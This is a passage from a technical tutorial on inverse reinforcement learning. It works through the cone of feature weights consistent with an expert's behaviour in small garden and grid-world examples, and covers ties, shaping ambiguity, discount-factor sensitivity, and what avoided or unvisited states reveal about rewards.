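Any weights that satisfy 4w(sun) + w(moving) ≥ 0 and w(moving) ≤ 0 therefore satisfy all four inequalities. In general, an inequality is redundant exactly when its vector is a sum of non-negative multiples of the other vectors.

Brown and Niekum use linear programming to find the redundant inequalities. They first scale the vectors to length one and discard duplicates and zeros. Then they take out one inequality at a time and search for the weights that violate it most while satisfying the rest. If no weights violate it, it is redundant. For a cone, the violation can be arbitrarily large, so in practice the solver needs a limit on the size of the weights. One pass through the list is enough if they remove each redundant inequality before testing the next. Otherwise, they might remove every inequality in a group that imply one another.

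### What sets the size of the cone

With two features, we can measure the cone by the share of all directions it contains. This share is 28% for the original garden. Adding the pond path reduces it to 21%, because a visitor who enjoyed moving would have used the path. Without the pond path, lowering the discount factor γ to 0.5 reduces the share from 28% to 18%, since the moving weight must then lie between −1 and 1/3 times the sun weight. A short-sighted visitor values the later hours in the sun less, so their willingness to move puts a tighter limit on how much they dislike moving.

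These differences in cone width come from the environment. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) sampled 200 layouts of a 2×3 grid with white and grey cells and a randomly placed terminal cell. They computed each cone from all the optimal demonstrations in its layout, so further demonstrations could not have narrowed it. Some cones were thin wedges, while others were much wider, typically in layouts with more grey cells.

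The cone extends without limit both ways along any vector u that is orthogonal to every difference vector, because adding any multiple of u to the weights leaves every comparison unchanged. We therefore cannot infer the component of w along u from the behaviour. The walk home has one difference vector, (1, −0.8, −0.2) for greenery, traffic and home, and both (1, 1, 1) and (0, 1, −4) are orthogonal to it. With weights (0, 1, −4), a walker gains 1 on the road, loses 4 for each step at home, and gets −12 by either route. Adding that reward to any other would not affect the choice.

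The number of such directions is the number of features minus the number of linearly independent difference vectors. For the walk, this is 3 − 1 = 2. This number is useful to compute before interpreting inferred weights, because no algorithm can recover a component that the behaviour doesn't depend on.

Larian and colleagues prove a version of this even for an observer who can obtain unlimited feedback, including the expert's ranking of any two trajectories. If u is orthogonal to every difference in feature counts between trajectories possible in the environment, the true weights plus any multiple of u fit all the feedback equally well. Distinguishing between these weights requires an environment with trajectories whose feature counts differ along u.

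### When features remove the shaping ambiguity

The unidentified directions have a simple interpretation. If u is orthogonal to every difference vector, then under the reward u·φ no action is better or worse than following the policy. Such a reward is degenerate, and the degenerate rewards are the shaping terms V − γPV. The unidentified directions are therefore exactly the shaping terms that we can write as weighted sums of the features. (If the features are redundant, so that some weighted sum of them is zero everywhere, those weights are unidentified as well, but this has no effect on the reward.)

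Without features, shaping gave the garden visitor's reward two free dimensions. Using sun and moving as features removes both. With these features, the reward for staying in the shade is zero. Shaping makes it 0.2 V(shade), so V(shade) must be zero. Shaping then gives −0.8 V(sun) for moving to the sun, 0.2 V(sun) for staying there and V(sun) for returning to the shade. With these features, the reward for returning must equal the sum of the other two, so V(sun) = −0.6 V(sun), and V(sun) must also be zero.

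The result depends on which features the observer picks. Adding a feature that equals 1 on every step would bring back one unidentified direction, because a constant reward is a shaping term. So would adding a feature for progress towards the sun, defined as γ times the sunniness of the next bench minus the sunniness of the current one. The observer can't infer the weights of such features from a visitor's behaviour.

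Removing the shaping ambiguity still leaves the 28% of directions between the cone's two sides. But *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that when the expert is softly optimal, a rank condition of this kind can be enough to identify the reward exactly. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) relate the identifiable directions to the curvature of the function that the learner minimises.

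### Ties flatten the cone

Suppose the visitor sometimes stays in the shade and sometimes moves to the sun. Both actions must then be optimal, so the inequality for the shade becomes an equality, 4w(sun) + w(moving) = 0. This equality and the condition for the sunny bench leave only the positive multiples of (1, −4). The observer now knows the exact rate at which the visitor trades sun against moving, and has identified the reward up to scale.

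A tie removes only one dimension from the cone, so it narrows down the weights less when there are more features. With ten features, a tie can still leave nine dimensions. Brown and Niekum show that this is a problem for methods that measure uncertainty by the cone's volume. A flat cone has no volume, so these methods give an uncertainty of zero after a single tie, however many dimensions remain.

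Real ties of this kind should be rare. According to *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), almost all reward functions have a single best action in each state, apart from equivalent actions. The same is true of weights, except that features introduce some additional ties. Two routes that pass the same trees at the same times have equal feature counts even if they go through different states. Their difference vector is zero, so they tie under any weights, and the expert's choice between them gives no information about the weights. If an expert mixes actions with different feature counts, a mistake or a softly optimal policy is usually a more plausible explanation than weights that make the actions tie exactly.

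### When only zero weights fit

The zero vector satisfies every inequality, so the cone always contains it. Sometimes it is the only vector in the cone, and then no non-zero weighting of the features makes the behaviour optimal.

This can't happen when each state-action pair has its own reward. If the expert's policy is deterministic, a reward of 0 for the action it takes in each state and −1 for every other action makes it the only optimal policy. A weighted sum of the chosen features may be unable to express such a reward.

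Komanduru and Honorio, in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the possibilities geometrically. They treat each inequality's coefficients as a point. A reward then corresponds to a plane through the origin, and it is feasible when all the points lie on one side of the plane or on the plane itself. What matters is where the origin lies relative to the convex hull of the points, which is the smallest convex shape that contains them all. This gives three regimes:

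- If the origin is inside the hull, every plane through it has points on both sides, and only the zero reward fits.
- If the origin is on the hull's boundary, some non-zero reward fits, but the policy always ties with another.
- If the origin is outside the hull, infinitely many rewards fit, even ignoring scale, and some make the policy strictly optimal.

Komanduru and Honorio give each state its own reward, but the picture also applies to difference vectors in weight space. The visitor who always stays on their current bench can illustrate any of the three regimes, depending on the features.

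| Features | Difference vectors | Origin | Weights that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | −4 and 4 | Inside the hull | Zero only |
| Shade, sun | (4, −4) and (−4, 4) | On the boundary | Equal weights |
| Sun, moving | (−4, −1) and (4, −1) | Outside the hull | w(moving) at most −4 times the size of w(sun) |

If sun is the only feature, staying in the shade requires its weight to be at most zero and staying in the sun requires it to be at least zero, so an agent that does both must have a weight of exactly zero. Adding a feature for moving allows the explanation that the agent prefers not to move.

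In Komanduru and Honorio's setting, the origin can never lie strictly inside the hull, because constant rewards always fit the behaviour. Each point's coordinates sum to zero, so the hull is flat and has no interior. The origin can lie strictly inside the hull when the features can't express a constant reward.

When the origin lies on the boundary of the hull and the observer has to estimate the transition probabilities, a small error moves the points and can put the origin on either side of the boundary. Komanduru and Honorio show that a guarantee in this case would require infinitely many samples. When the origin lies outside the hull, a finite number is enough. This number grows as 1/β², where β is the margin by which some reward, scaled so that the absolute values of its entries sum to one, satisfies every inequality.

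### Wrong or missing features

A cone that contains only zero is a clear sign that either the features or the assumption that the expert is optimal is wrong. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) gives an example with five cells in a row, worth −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 from left to right. The expert goes right and then alternates between the last two cells. The learner's only feature marks the middle cell.

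The expert walks into the middle from the second cell when they could have turned away, so the weight must be at least zero. The expert turns away from the middle at the fourth cell, so the weight must also be at most zero, and is therefore zero. A learner that only matches the expert's feature counts may do very badly, because a policy that goes left and alternates between the first two cells visits the middle as often as the expert does.

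Haug and colleagues measure the danger with a quantity they call the teaching risk. If the learner sees only some of the features, the teaching risk is the length of the part of the true weight vector for the features it can't see, after scaling the whole vector to length one. If the learner matches the expert's counts on the features it can see, their true returns differ by at most the teaching risk times the distance between their full feature counts.

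They also prove that, whenever the teaching risk is positive, the expert's optimal policy is suboptimal under every reward the learner can express. But the zero reward is an exception, and the proof assumes that the set of achievable feature counts has a smooth boundary. With finitely many states and actions, this set is a polytope. At a corner, a whole cone of weights makes the same policy optimal, and that cone may include weights that ignore the hidden features, so the learner may not be able to tell that a feature is missing.

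The walk home is a counterexample. The true weights on greenery, traffic and home are (0.2, −0.5, 1). If the observer's only feature is greenery, the teaching risk is 0.98, close to its maximum of 1. Yet any positive weight on greenery explains the choice of the park perfectly, so the observer has no sign of a problem. The error appears only if the park closes, when the back alley is best under the true weights but the green, busy main road ranks first under the inferred weight.

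### Does every weight in the cone reproduce the behaviour?

Even with the right features, the observer typically has a cone of weights to choose from. The choice would matter less if all of them led to equally good behaviour in the original environment. Brown and Niekum claim in their Proposition 1 that any weight vector in the cone has zero policy loss unless its reward is constant. Policy loss is the return, measured by the true reward, that an agent gives up by acting optimally for the inferred reward.

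The claim is false on the boundary of the cone. The expert's policy is optimal for the weights there, but other policies are too, and an agent may choose one of those. Suppose there is no pond path, the garden visitor's true weights are (1, 0), so that only sun matters, and the agent starts in the shade.

| Inferred weights (sun, moving) | Position | Optimal behaviour | Policy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
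| (1, −1) | Interior | Move to the sun and stay | 0 |
| (1, −4) | Boundary | Move to the sun, or stay in the shade | 0 to 4 |
| (9, 4) | Boundary | Move to the sun, then stay or go back and forth | 0 to 1.8 |

The expert's return is 4, so an agent with weights (1, −4) may lose all of it. Brown and Niekum assume that an optimal policy chooses tied actions with equal probability. Under that assumption, the agent in the shade moves with probability 1/2 at each step, so its return is 3.33 and its loss is 0.67.

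Excluding constant rewards doesn't exclude every degenerate reward either. In the walk home, the weights (0, 1, −4) give a reward that varies between states but makes both routes equally good. An agent who took the road would lose 0.4.

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) note in *Value Alignment Verification* that a non-zero reward on the boundary can have several optimal policies, some of which may be suboptimal for the human whose values the agent is meant to share. Their stricter test requires every policy that is optimal for the inferred reward to be optimal for the true one.

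All weights in the interior of the cone pass this test. Every inequality with a non-zero difference vector is strict there, so the only actions that tie with the expert's have the same feature counts. Those actions also tie under the true weights, so choosing them causes no loss. If observed ties have lowered the cone's dimension, we take its interior within its span. An inequality that holds with equality at an interior point must then hold with equality throughout the cone, including at the true weights. This repaired version of the proposition doesn't need to exclude constant rewards. If a constant reward is in the interior, every reward in the cone is degenerate, including the true one, so no policy has any loss.

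Linear programmes are prone to return boundary weights because they tend to pick corners of the region they search. Other methods, such as maximum likelihood, are less prone to this. Maximum likelihood favours weights that make the expert's actions clearly better than the alternatives, so it tends to avoid the boundary. When Brown and Niekum chose demonstrations to determine the cone in 20 random 9×9 grids with eight features, a maximum-likelihood learner had an average policy loss of 0.001 and chose a wrong action in 0.7% of states.

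Weights just inside the boundary are safe only if the agent plans accurately. With weights of (1, −3.9), going to the sunny bench is worth 0.1 and staying in the shade forever is worth 0. A planner that accepts any policy within 0.1 of the best could choose to stay, which would lose the full 4 under the true weights.

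## A six-cell grid world worked by hand

Brown and Niekum illustrate the weight cone with a grid of two rows and three columns, small enough that we can check every inequality by hand. The table shows each cell's colour and the expert's move there.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | White, finish | Grey, go left | White, go down |
| Bottom | White, go up | White, go left | White, go left |

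An agent can try to move up, down, left or right from any cell except the finish. Every move succeeds, except that moving into an outer wall leaves the agent in place. The discount factor γ is 0.9. Each step on a white cell earns w₀ and each step on the grey cell earns w₁. The finish is also white, so entering it earns w₀ once, and then the task ends.

From the top right corner, the shortest route to the finish takes two moves and crosses the grey cell. The expert takes four moves instead, going down and then along the bottom row. We want to know which weights make this policy optimal.

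### Fifteen inequalities, two of which matter

We compute the expert's feature counts from each cell by working backwards from the finish. For each white cell, we multiply the counts from the next cell on the expert's path by 0.9, then add 1 to the white count.

| Starting cell | White | Grey |
|---|---|---|
| Finish | 1 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 1.9 | 0 |
| Bottom middle | 2.71 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 3.439 | 0 |
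| Top right | 4.0951 | 0 |
| Grey | 0.9 | 1 |

Five cells with three rejected moves each give fifteen inequalities. Both moves in a comparison start from the same cell, so after dividing by γ we only need to compare the counts of the two cells they lead to. For example, in the bottom left cell the expert moves up to the finish, which has a white count of 1, instead of bumping into the wall and staying in the bottom left cell, which has a white count of 1.9. This requires (1 − 1.9)w₀ ≥ 0, so w₀ ≤ 0.

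Twelve of the fifteen inequalities involve only white cells, and all twelve reduce to w₀ ≤ 0. If white cells had a positive reward, the expert would do better to delay finishing and collect more of it. The other three involve the grey cell.

| Cell | Rejected move | Difference in counts (white, grey) | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | Up, into the wall | (0.1, −1) | w₁ ≤ 0.1w₀ |
| Bottom middle | Up, to grey | (1, −1) | w₁ ≤ w₀ |
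| Top right | Left, to grey | (2.539, −1) | w₁ ≤ 2.539w₀ |

Since w₀ is at most zero, the last requirement implies the other two. The whole cone is therefore

w₀ ≤ 0 and w₁ ≤ 2.539w₀,

which agrees with Brown and Niekum's result.

We can also get the number 2.539 by comparing the two routes from the top right corner directly. The long route visits five white cells, and the short one visits a white cell, the grey cell and the finish. The expert prefers the long route if

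w₀ + γw₀ + γ²w₀ + γ³w₀ + γ⁴w₀ ≥ w₀ + γw₁ + γ²w₀.

The first and third terms on the left also appear on the right, so they cancel. Dividing what remains by γ gives

(1 + γ² + γ³)w₀ ≥ w₁,

and 1 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 2.539. The detour replaces one visit to the grey cell with three visits to white cells, two of which come later and so count for less. An expert who accepts this must find grey at least 2.539 times as bad as white.

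Weights of (−1, −3) and (−1, −100) satisfy both conditions, but weights of (−1, −2) don't. The cone's edges point along (0, −1) and (−1, −2.539). The angle between them is arctan(1/2.539), or about 21.5 degrees, which is 6% of all directions.

As in the garden, weights on the cone's edges are unsafe choices for a learner. An agent with weights (0, −1) has no reason to finish, because moving around the white cells carries no penalty. Brown and colleagues also mention this edge case for a similar grid. If the true weights are (−1, −3), an agent that starts in the top right corner and never finishes earns −10, while the expert earns −4.10, so the policy loss is 5.90. On the other edge, the agent is indifferent between the two routes, and crossing the grey cell would give a policy loss of 0.41.

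### What the other weights would make the expert do

The remaining 94% of directions produce different behaviour. We can find the boundaries by comparing routes, as above, and by comparing the value of finishing with the value of staying on one colour for ever, which is 10w₀ on white and 10w₁ on grey.

| Weights | Optimal behaviour | Share of directions |
|---|---|---|
| w₀ < 0 and w₁ < 2.539w₀ | Finish, always avoiding grey | 6.0% |
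| 2.539w₀ < w₁ < w₀ < 0 | Finish, crossing grey only from the top right | 6.5% |
| w₀ < w₁ < 0.1w₀ | Finish, crossing grey from every white cell except the bottom left | 10.9% |
| 0.1w₀ < w₁ < 0 | Finish from the bottom left; otherwise go to grey and stay | 1.6% |
| w₁ > 0 and w₁ > w₀ | Go to grey and stay | 37.5% |
| w₀ > 0 and w₁ < w₀ | Stay on white cells and never finish | 37.5% |

An expert with weights of (−1, −2) falls in the second row. From the top right, crossing grey earns −3.61 and going round earns −4.10, so the expert crosses. From the bottom middle, both routes to the finish take two moves, so the expert goes round. This expert and the original both dislike grey more than white, and they act differently in only one cell.

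In the fourth row, the agent stays on the grey cell for ever, even though both weights are negative. Entering the finish carries the same penalty as a step on white. When the grey penalty is less than a tenth of the white one, the total penalty for staying on grey for ever is smaller than the penalty for one step into the finish.

In three quarters of all directions, the agent never finishes, wherever it starts. The observer therefore learns mostly from seeing the expert finish. The detour then rules out most of the remaining quarter.

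### A demonstration from the bottom row

Suppose the observer doesn't know the full policy and sees only one trajectory, which starts in the bottom right corner and runs along the bottom row to the finish. The expert passes directly below the grey cell and doesn't enter it. The inequalities for the three cells where the expert acts reduce to

w₁ ≤ w₀ ≤ 0.

Brown and Niekum call these weights w₂ and w₁ in their appendix, but w₁ and w₀ in the rest of the paper. The new cone spans 45 degrees, or 12.5% of all directions, which is about twice as wide as before. It covers the first two rows of the table of behaviours, because the experts in those rows act identically along the bottom row of the grid.

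The demonstration doesn't even show that the expert dislikes grey more than white. The equal weights (−1, −1) are on the edge of the cone, and with them the expert would be indifferent between going up and going left from the bottom middle cell.

A learner that picked a direction at random from this cone would have a 52% chance of picking one that makes it cross grey from the top right. With true weights of (−1, −3), that mistake lowers its return by 0.41. Brown and Niekum note that a demonstration starting in the top right corner would have given the same cone as the full policy, because it passes through all three bottom-row cells and adds the one choice that requires a detour.

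### Changing the discount factor or the finish

The factor 1 + γ² + γ³ depends on how much the expert values later steps. At γ = 0.5 it is only 1.375, and the cone widens to 36 degrees. A short-sighted expert may go round because most of the detour's penalty comes late, so the choice is weaker evidence of a strong dislike of grey. An observer who assumes γ = 0.5 when the expert's discount factor is 0.9 would wrongly accept weights of (−1, −2), under which the expert would have crossed.

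The reward for finishing matters as well. Suppose entering the finish earns nothing. The comparison from the top right is then

w₀ + γw₀ + γ²w₀ + γ³w₀ ≥ w₀ + γw₁,

which gives w₁ ≤ (1 + γ + γ²)w₀ = 2.71w₀. The factor is slightly higher than before because the detour has lost one small advantage. When entering the finish was costly, going round delayed that cost by two steps. As γ approaches 1, delay stops mattering and both factors approach 3, the number of extra white cells on the detour.

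Treating the finish as a white cell where the agent stays forever and keeps earning w₀ makes a much larger difference. This happens if we apply Ng and Russell's theorem with a transition from the finish back to itself. Every white cell can then provide the same endless stream of white rewards, so finishing has no special value. The only remaining condition is w₁ ≤ w₀, which holds for half of all directions. To reproduce the factor of 2.539, the finish needs a row of zeros in the transition matrix, so that nothing follows it.

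| Reward at the finish | Conditions on the weights | Share of directions |
|---|---|---|
| w₀ once | w₀ ≤ 0, w₁ ≤ 2.539w₀ | 6.0% |
| Nothing | w₀ ≤ 0, w₁ ≤ 2.71w₀ | 5.6% |
| w₀ for ever | w₁ ≤ w₀ | 50% |

The expert's moves are the same in all three cases. An observer who is vague about what happens after the last step could easily use the wrong row.

### Why a constant shift is not harmless here

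In a task that never ends, adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change which behaviour is optimal. In the grid with an endless white finish, for example, adding a constant to both weights doesn't affect whether w₁ ≤ w₀. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) proves that this is the only change to the expert's unknown reward that leaves optimal behaviour the same when that reward is added to a different known reward in each task.

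But in a task that ends, a constant shift can change the best policy. Suppose the true weights are (−1, −3), and we add 2 to both to get (1, −1). The next table gives the returns of three plans from the top right corner, and also shows what happens if we subtract 1.

| Plan | (−1, −3) | Add 2: (1, −1) | Subtract 1: (−2, −4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go round | −4.10 | 4.10 | −8.19 |
| Cross grey | −4.51 | 0.91 | −7.22 |
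| Stay on white for ever | −10 | 10 | −20 |

With the original weights, going round is best. Adding 2 to each weight makes the agent stay forever, and subtracting 1 makes it cross the grey cell. The best plan changes because the plans last for different lengths of time. Adding c to each weight changes a plan's return by c times the discounted number of cells visited, which is 4.10 for going round, 2.71 for crossing and 10 for staying. For these weights, the expert's policy remains optimal only if c is between about −0.30 and 1.

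This is a problem for conventions that fix the reward's zero point. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* suggests choosing a reference state and setting its reward to zero, which is harmless in that paper's setting. In the grid, making white the reference would turn (−1, −3) into (0, −2), which is on the edge of the cone, where the agent has no reason to finish.

The shift becomes harmless if we also correct the last reward. *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems* (De Asis, Elsayed and He, 2026) derives the correction from potential shaping. It treats the end of a task as a state that loops back to itself forever with zero reward. Shifting every reward by c would also add c at each step of that loop, so the last reward has to increase by the discounted total, c/(1 − γ), instead of just c. For c = 2 and γ = 0.9, this is 20, so entering the finish earns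 −1 + 20 = 19. The returns become 15.90 for going round, 15.49 for crossing and 10 for staying. Each is 20 more than under the original weights, so the order is the same.

The same problem occurs in adversarial imitation learning, where the learner's reward comes from a classifier trained to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's. According to *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020), rewards that are always positive bias the learner towards surviving, and rewards that are always negative bias it towards ending the task. Our shifted agent went wrong in the same two ways. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) proposes learning a separate reward for the state after the task ends, marked by an extra indicator feature. The paper also derives a closed-form return for that state, with the same division by 1 − γ, but reports that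 using it directly was much less stable.

### Giving the finish its own weight

We can add such a feature to the grid. Let entering the finish earn t, a third unknown weight, instead of w₀. The comparison between the two routes and the condition for finishing at all become

w₁ ≤ 2.71w₀ − 0.171t

w₀ ≤ 0.1t.

Setting t = w₀ gives back the factor of 2.539, and setting t = 0 gives 2.71.

The observer can no longer tell whether the expert dislikes white cells, because the earlier conclusion that white is bad depended on assuming that the finish was an ordinary white cell. For example, with w₀ = 1, w₁ = −1 and t = 20, going round earns 16.56, crossing earns 16.30 and staying on white for ever earns 10. This expert likes white cells but wants to reach the finish more. The two inequalities together still imply w₁ ≤ w₀, so the observer knows that grey is no better than white.

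Adding any multiple of (1, 1, 10) to the weights (w₀, w₁, t) leaves both inequalities unchanged. This is the corrected constant shift again, so the third feature has brought back an unidentified shaping direction.

That direction depends on γ, so the inferred weights are sensitive to small errors in γ. Adding 100 times (1, 1, 10) to the original weights, (−1, −3, −1), gives (99, 97, 999). At γ = 0.9 these weights give the expert's policy. But at γ = 0.91, staying on white for ever is worth 1,100, while finishing from the bottom left is worth only 1,008, so the agent never finishes. Skalse and Abate prove that a small error in the assumed discount factor doesn't guarantee a small error in the inferred reward. Their result covers every model of behaviour that potential shaping leaves unchanged, including optimal behaviour. With only the two colour weights, though, a small change in γ moves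 the edge of the cone only slightly.

### What the grid leaves out

The original grid shows how a single detour can quantify a preference. It also makes the inference look simpler than it usually is, partly because every move succeeds. An expert who wants to avoid grey can always do so, which means the expert's behaviour sets no limit on how bad grey might be.

Suppose instead that moving left from the bottom middle cell sends the agent up onto grey one time in ten. The expert's policy stays the same. Recomputing the feature counts gives

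82w₀ ≤ w₁ ≤ 2.67w₀.

The upper bound on w₁ is tighter than before because the expert takes the detour even though it now carries some risk of grey. There is also a lower bound, because if grey were more than 82 times as bad as white, the expert would stay on a white cell forever rather than risk the slip. The observer can infer the lower bound only because the expert accepts this risk, which does not exist in the deterministic grid.

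With only two features, the cone lies in a plane and has at most two edges, so at most two inequalities would matter however many cells we added to the grid. A single tie would also be enough to identify both weights up to scale, as in the garden. With three or more features, there is no such limit on the number of inequalities that matter, and the observer may need to see many different choices to find all the cone's sides.

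The 6% is specific to this arrangement of cells, and Larian and colleagues show that another grid with the same two features can leave a wider cone.

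## What avoided and unvisited states reveal

An expert's path usually misses most of the states in an environment. A state may be missing for several reasons, and each reason limits the state's possible reward differently.

| Why the state is missing | Example | What the observer learns about its reward |
|---|---|---|
| The expert steered round it | A grey cell on the shortest route | An upper limit |
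| It was never worth the trip | A grey cell thirty steps away | An upper limit, often too high to be useful |
| The environment didn't offer it | Lava, on a map without lava | Nothing |
| Nobody saw the expert act there | The shady bench, for a visitor who starts in the sun | It depends on what the observer knows about the expert and the environment |

### Avoidance gives an upper limit only

Suppose the expert never enters a grey cell. If we lower the reward for grey, the expert's return stays the same, while the return of any plan that enters grey falls. The expert's plan was already the best, so it remains the best however far we lower the reward. Avoiding grey cells is therefore consistent with mildly disliking them and with regarding them as catastrophic. If we raise the reward far enough, though, a plan that enters grey becomes better than the expert's.

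The penalties on avoided actions can be any size. The same freedom applies to the weight of a feature that is never negative and that the expert never collects.

We can put a lower limit on a grey cell's reward only if we see the expert cross one. Suppose each white step has reward −1 and each grey step has reward −g, without discounting. If the shortest route crosses one grey cell and going round adds two steps, the detour replaces the grey cell with three white ones, so an expert who takes it must have g ≥ 3. Suppose that elsewhere the detour adds four steps, replacing the grey cell with five white ones. If the expert crosses there, g ≤ 5. Together, the two choices put g between 3 and 5. If the expert had taken both detours, we would know only that g ≥ 5, with no upper limit.

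On a grid without diagonal moves, two routes between the same cells always differ by an even number of steps, so choices about a single grey cell can only compare g with odd numbers. Routes through several grey cells also allow comparisons with values in between. If a detour adds m steps and avoids n grey cells, the choice of whether to take it compares g with 1 + m/n. For example, an expert who adds six steps to avoid two grey cells must have g ≥ 4.

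If the expert accepts a risk of grey, that also puts an upper limit on g, as the slip in the six-cell grid did. Suppose the expert takes a path that saves two steps but has a 1% chance of replacing one white cell with a grey one. The expected extra penalty is 0.01(g − 1), which can't be more than the 2 saved, so g ≤ 201. With a smaller risk, the limit would be higher.

A walker who doesn't always take the best route can also supply the missing evidence. Suppose we know that a second walker's route is never worse than the best one by more than 1, and this walker crosses grey when going round would add two steps. Crossing is worse than the detour by g − 3, which can be at most 1, so g ≤ 4.

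*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* proves a general result of this kind, again for non-negative rewards that sum to one. Suppose the existing recordings cover n state-action pairs, and a new demonstrator spends a share α of discounted time on other pairs. If we know that the new demonstrator's loss per step is below α/n, the new recording is certain to shrink the feasible reward set. It rules out, for example, the reward that is 1/n on every pair already covered and zero elsewhere. The earlier demonstrators earn 1/n at every step, which is the maximum, so this reward fits them perfectly. The new demonstrator falls short of the maximum by α/n, which is more than the allowed loss, so the reward no longer fits.

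The condition is demanding. If 20 pairs are already covered and a new demonstrator spends a tenth of its time outside them, its loss must be below 0.005. But the condition is only sufficient, so less accurate demonstrators may also shrink the set.

### Distance weakens the evidence

An expert may also ignore a state because it is too far away. Suppose the expert passes through k white cells and then finishes. In another direction, beyond d white cells, is a grey cell where the expert could stand for ever. Each white cell gives −1, finishing gives nothing, and each step on grey gives w₁. The returns are

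finish: −(1 + γ + … + γᵏ⁻¹) = −(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ)

go to grey: −(1 − γᵈ)/(1 − γ) + γᵈw₁/(1 − γ).

Finishing is at least as good if the first return is no lower than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − γ gives

γᵏ − 1 ≥ γᵈ − 1 + γᵈw₁,

and cancelling the −1 and dividing by γᵈ gives

w₁ ≤ γ^(k−d) − 1.

The table shows this upper limit for an expert who finishes after three white cells.

| White cells before grey (d) | Limit on w₁, γ = 0.9 | Limit on w₁, γ = 0.99 |
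|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.19 | −0.02 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 5.00 | 0.19 |
| 30 | 16.2 | 0.31 |

If the expert ignores a grey cell that is closer than the finish, this shows that the expert dislikes standing there, but if the cell is further away than the finish, the expert may ignore it despite liking it. For example, at γ = 0.9, a cell thirty steps away could give a reward of 16 at every step forever, and the expert would still be right to go to the finish. Those rewards would be worth 160 on arrival, but discounting over thirty steps reduces this to less than 7, while the penalty for walking there is more than 9.

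The limit also depends heavily on the discount factor. An observer who assumes γ = 0.99 would conclude that the distant cell's reward is at most 0.31 per step. If the expert's discount factor is actually 0.9, the true reward could be fifty times higher.

The evidence is stronger when the expert passes a nearby grey cell on a long walk to the finish, but only up to a limit. For d = 1, the bound approaches −1 as k grows, so even from a very long walk the observer learns only that standing on grey is about as bad as walking on white, or worse.

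### Features the environment lacks

If the expert can't reach a state, that state's reward doesn't affect the return of any plan. It has a coefficient of zero in every inequality, so it can be any number. If the reward is linear in features, the expert's behaviour can still constrain the reward of an unreachable state that shares its features with reachable ones. For example, a grey cell behind a wall has the same weight that the observer inferred from other grey cells. But the weight of a feature that appears in no reachable state is unconstrained.

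In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) studied what a robot should do about such a feature. In their example, a designer writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target. The designer considers only dirt, which is fine to cross, and grass, which the robot should avoid. The training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass. The robot is then used on a map that is 5% lava. The designer would want it to avoid lava, but the written reward doesn't penalise lava, so a robot that takes the reward literally may drive straight through.

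Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environment they had in mind. The robot therefore treats the behaviour that the written reward would produce on the training map roughly as expert demonstrations. The training map has no lava, so the lava weight doesn't affect behaviour there. The robot therefore learns nothing about lava, even though the designer wrote a complete reward.

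To handle this uncertainty, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot draw a sample of possible weights and choose the path whose lowest reward across the sample is highest. Maximising the average reward would ignore the uncertainty, because the average of several linear rewards is the reward with the average weights. If positive and negative lava weights are equally likely, their average is zero and the robot treats lava as harmless. They found that the robot using the worst-case method entered lava less often than one that took the written reward literally.

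Worst-case planning also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that might be good, such as a pot of gold. Another problem is that the robot's choices depend on where the zero point of each feature is. If we shift the features so that one of two actions has a value of zero under all weights, the robot will choose that action unless the other is better under every weight in the sample. The researchers therefore had to measure rewards against a baseline, and the average feature counts from the training map worked best.

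In a harder version, the robot had no lava feature. Each terrain produced its own pattern of 50 measurements, and the designer fitted a linear reward to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target. Some weights that fit the training map penalised lava's measurements, so the cautious robot still avoided lava. All methods did much worse when the designer first trained a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target. The classifier had to give lava one of these labels, and sometimes labelled it as target.

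Two features can also be present but always occur together. In another version of the experiment, the robot had two terrain sensors that always agreed on the training map. Shifting weight from one sensor to the other didn't change the robot's behaviour there, so the training map couldn't show which sensor mattered. On the test map, one sensor read lava as a target and the other read it as grass. The cautious robot went to a target on which both sensors agreed.

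### States where nobody saw the expert act

The weight cone's inequalities depend on what the expert would do after a rejected action, which may lead to states that a demonstration doesn't show. Brown and Niekum's cone for a demonstration keeps only the inequalities for the states it visits, but still takes the feature counts from the full policy.

Suppose the garden visitor starts in the sun and stays there, with γ = 0.8 and features for sun and moving. We already have the feature counts for staying, (5, 0), and for leaving and coming straight back, (4.2, 1.8). Leaving and then staying in the shade gives (1, 1). Comparing each way of leaving with staying in the sun gives

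4w(sun) ≥ 9w(moving), if the visitor would come back

4w(sun) ≥ w(moving), if the visitor would stay in the shade.

An observer who knows that the visitor would come back, and uses only the inequality for the sunny bench, gets the first line. But that line allows weights of (−1, −1), which describe a visitor who dislikes both sun and moving. Such a visitor would lose 5 by staying and only 2 by leaving for good, so the recorded behaviour would not be optimal.

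The recording is optimal exactly when both inequalities hold. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, prove this in general for tasks with a fixed number of steps. In every state the expert reaches, the expert's action must be at least as good as the alternatives, whatever the policy does in states the expert never reaches.

| What the observer uses | Share of directions |
|---|---|
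| The inequality for the sunny bench, assuming the visitor would come back | 50% |
| The recording, with every possible continuation | 36% |
| The full policy, including the move from shade to sun | 28% |

The full policy shows that the visitor likes the sun, but the recording doesn't, because a visitor with weights of (−1, −5) would also stay. That visitor dislikes the sun but finds moving worse. An observer who treated the recording as a full policy would wrongly rule this visitor out.

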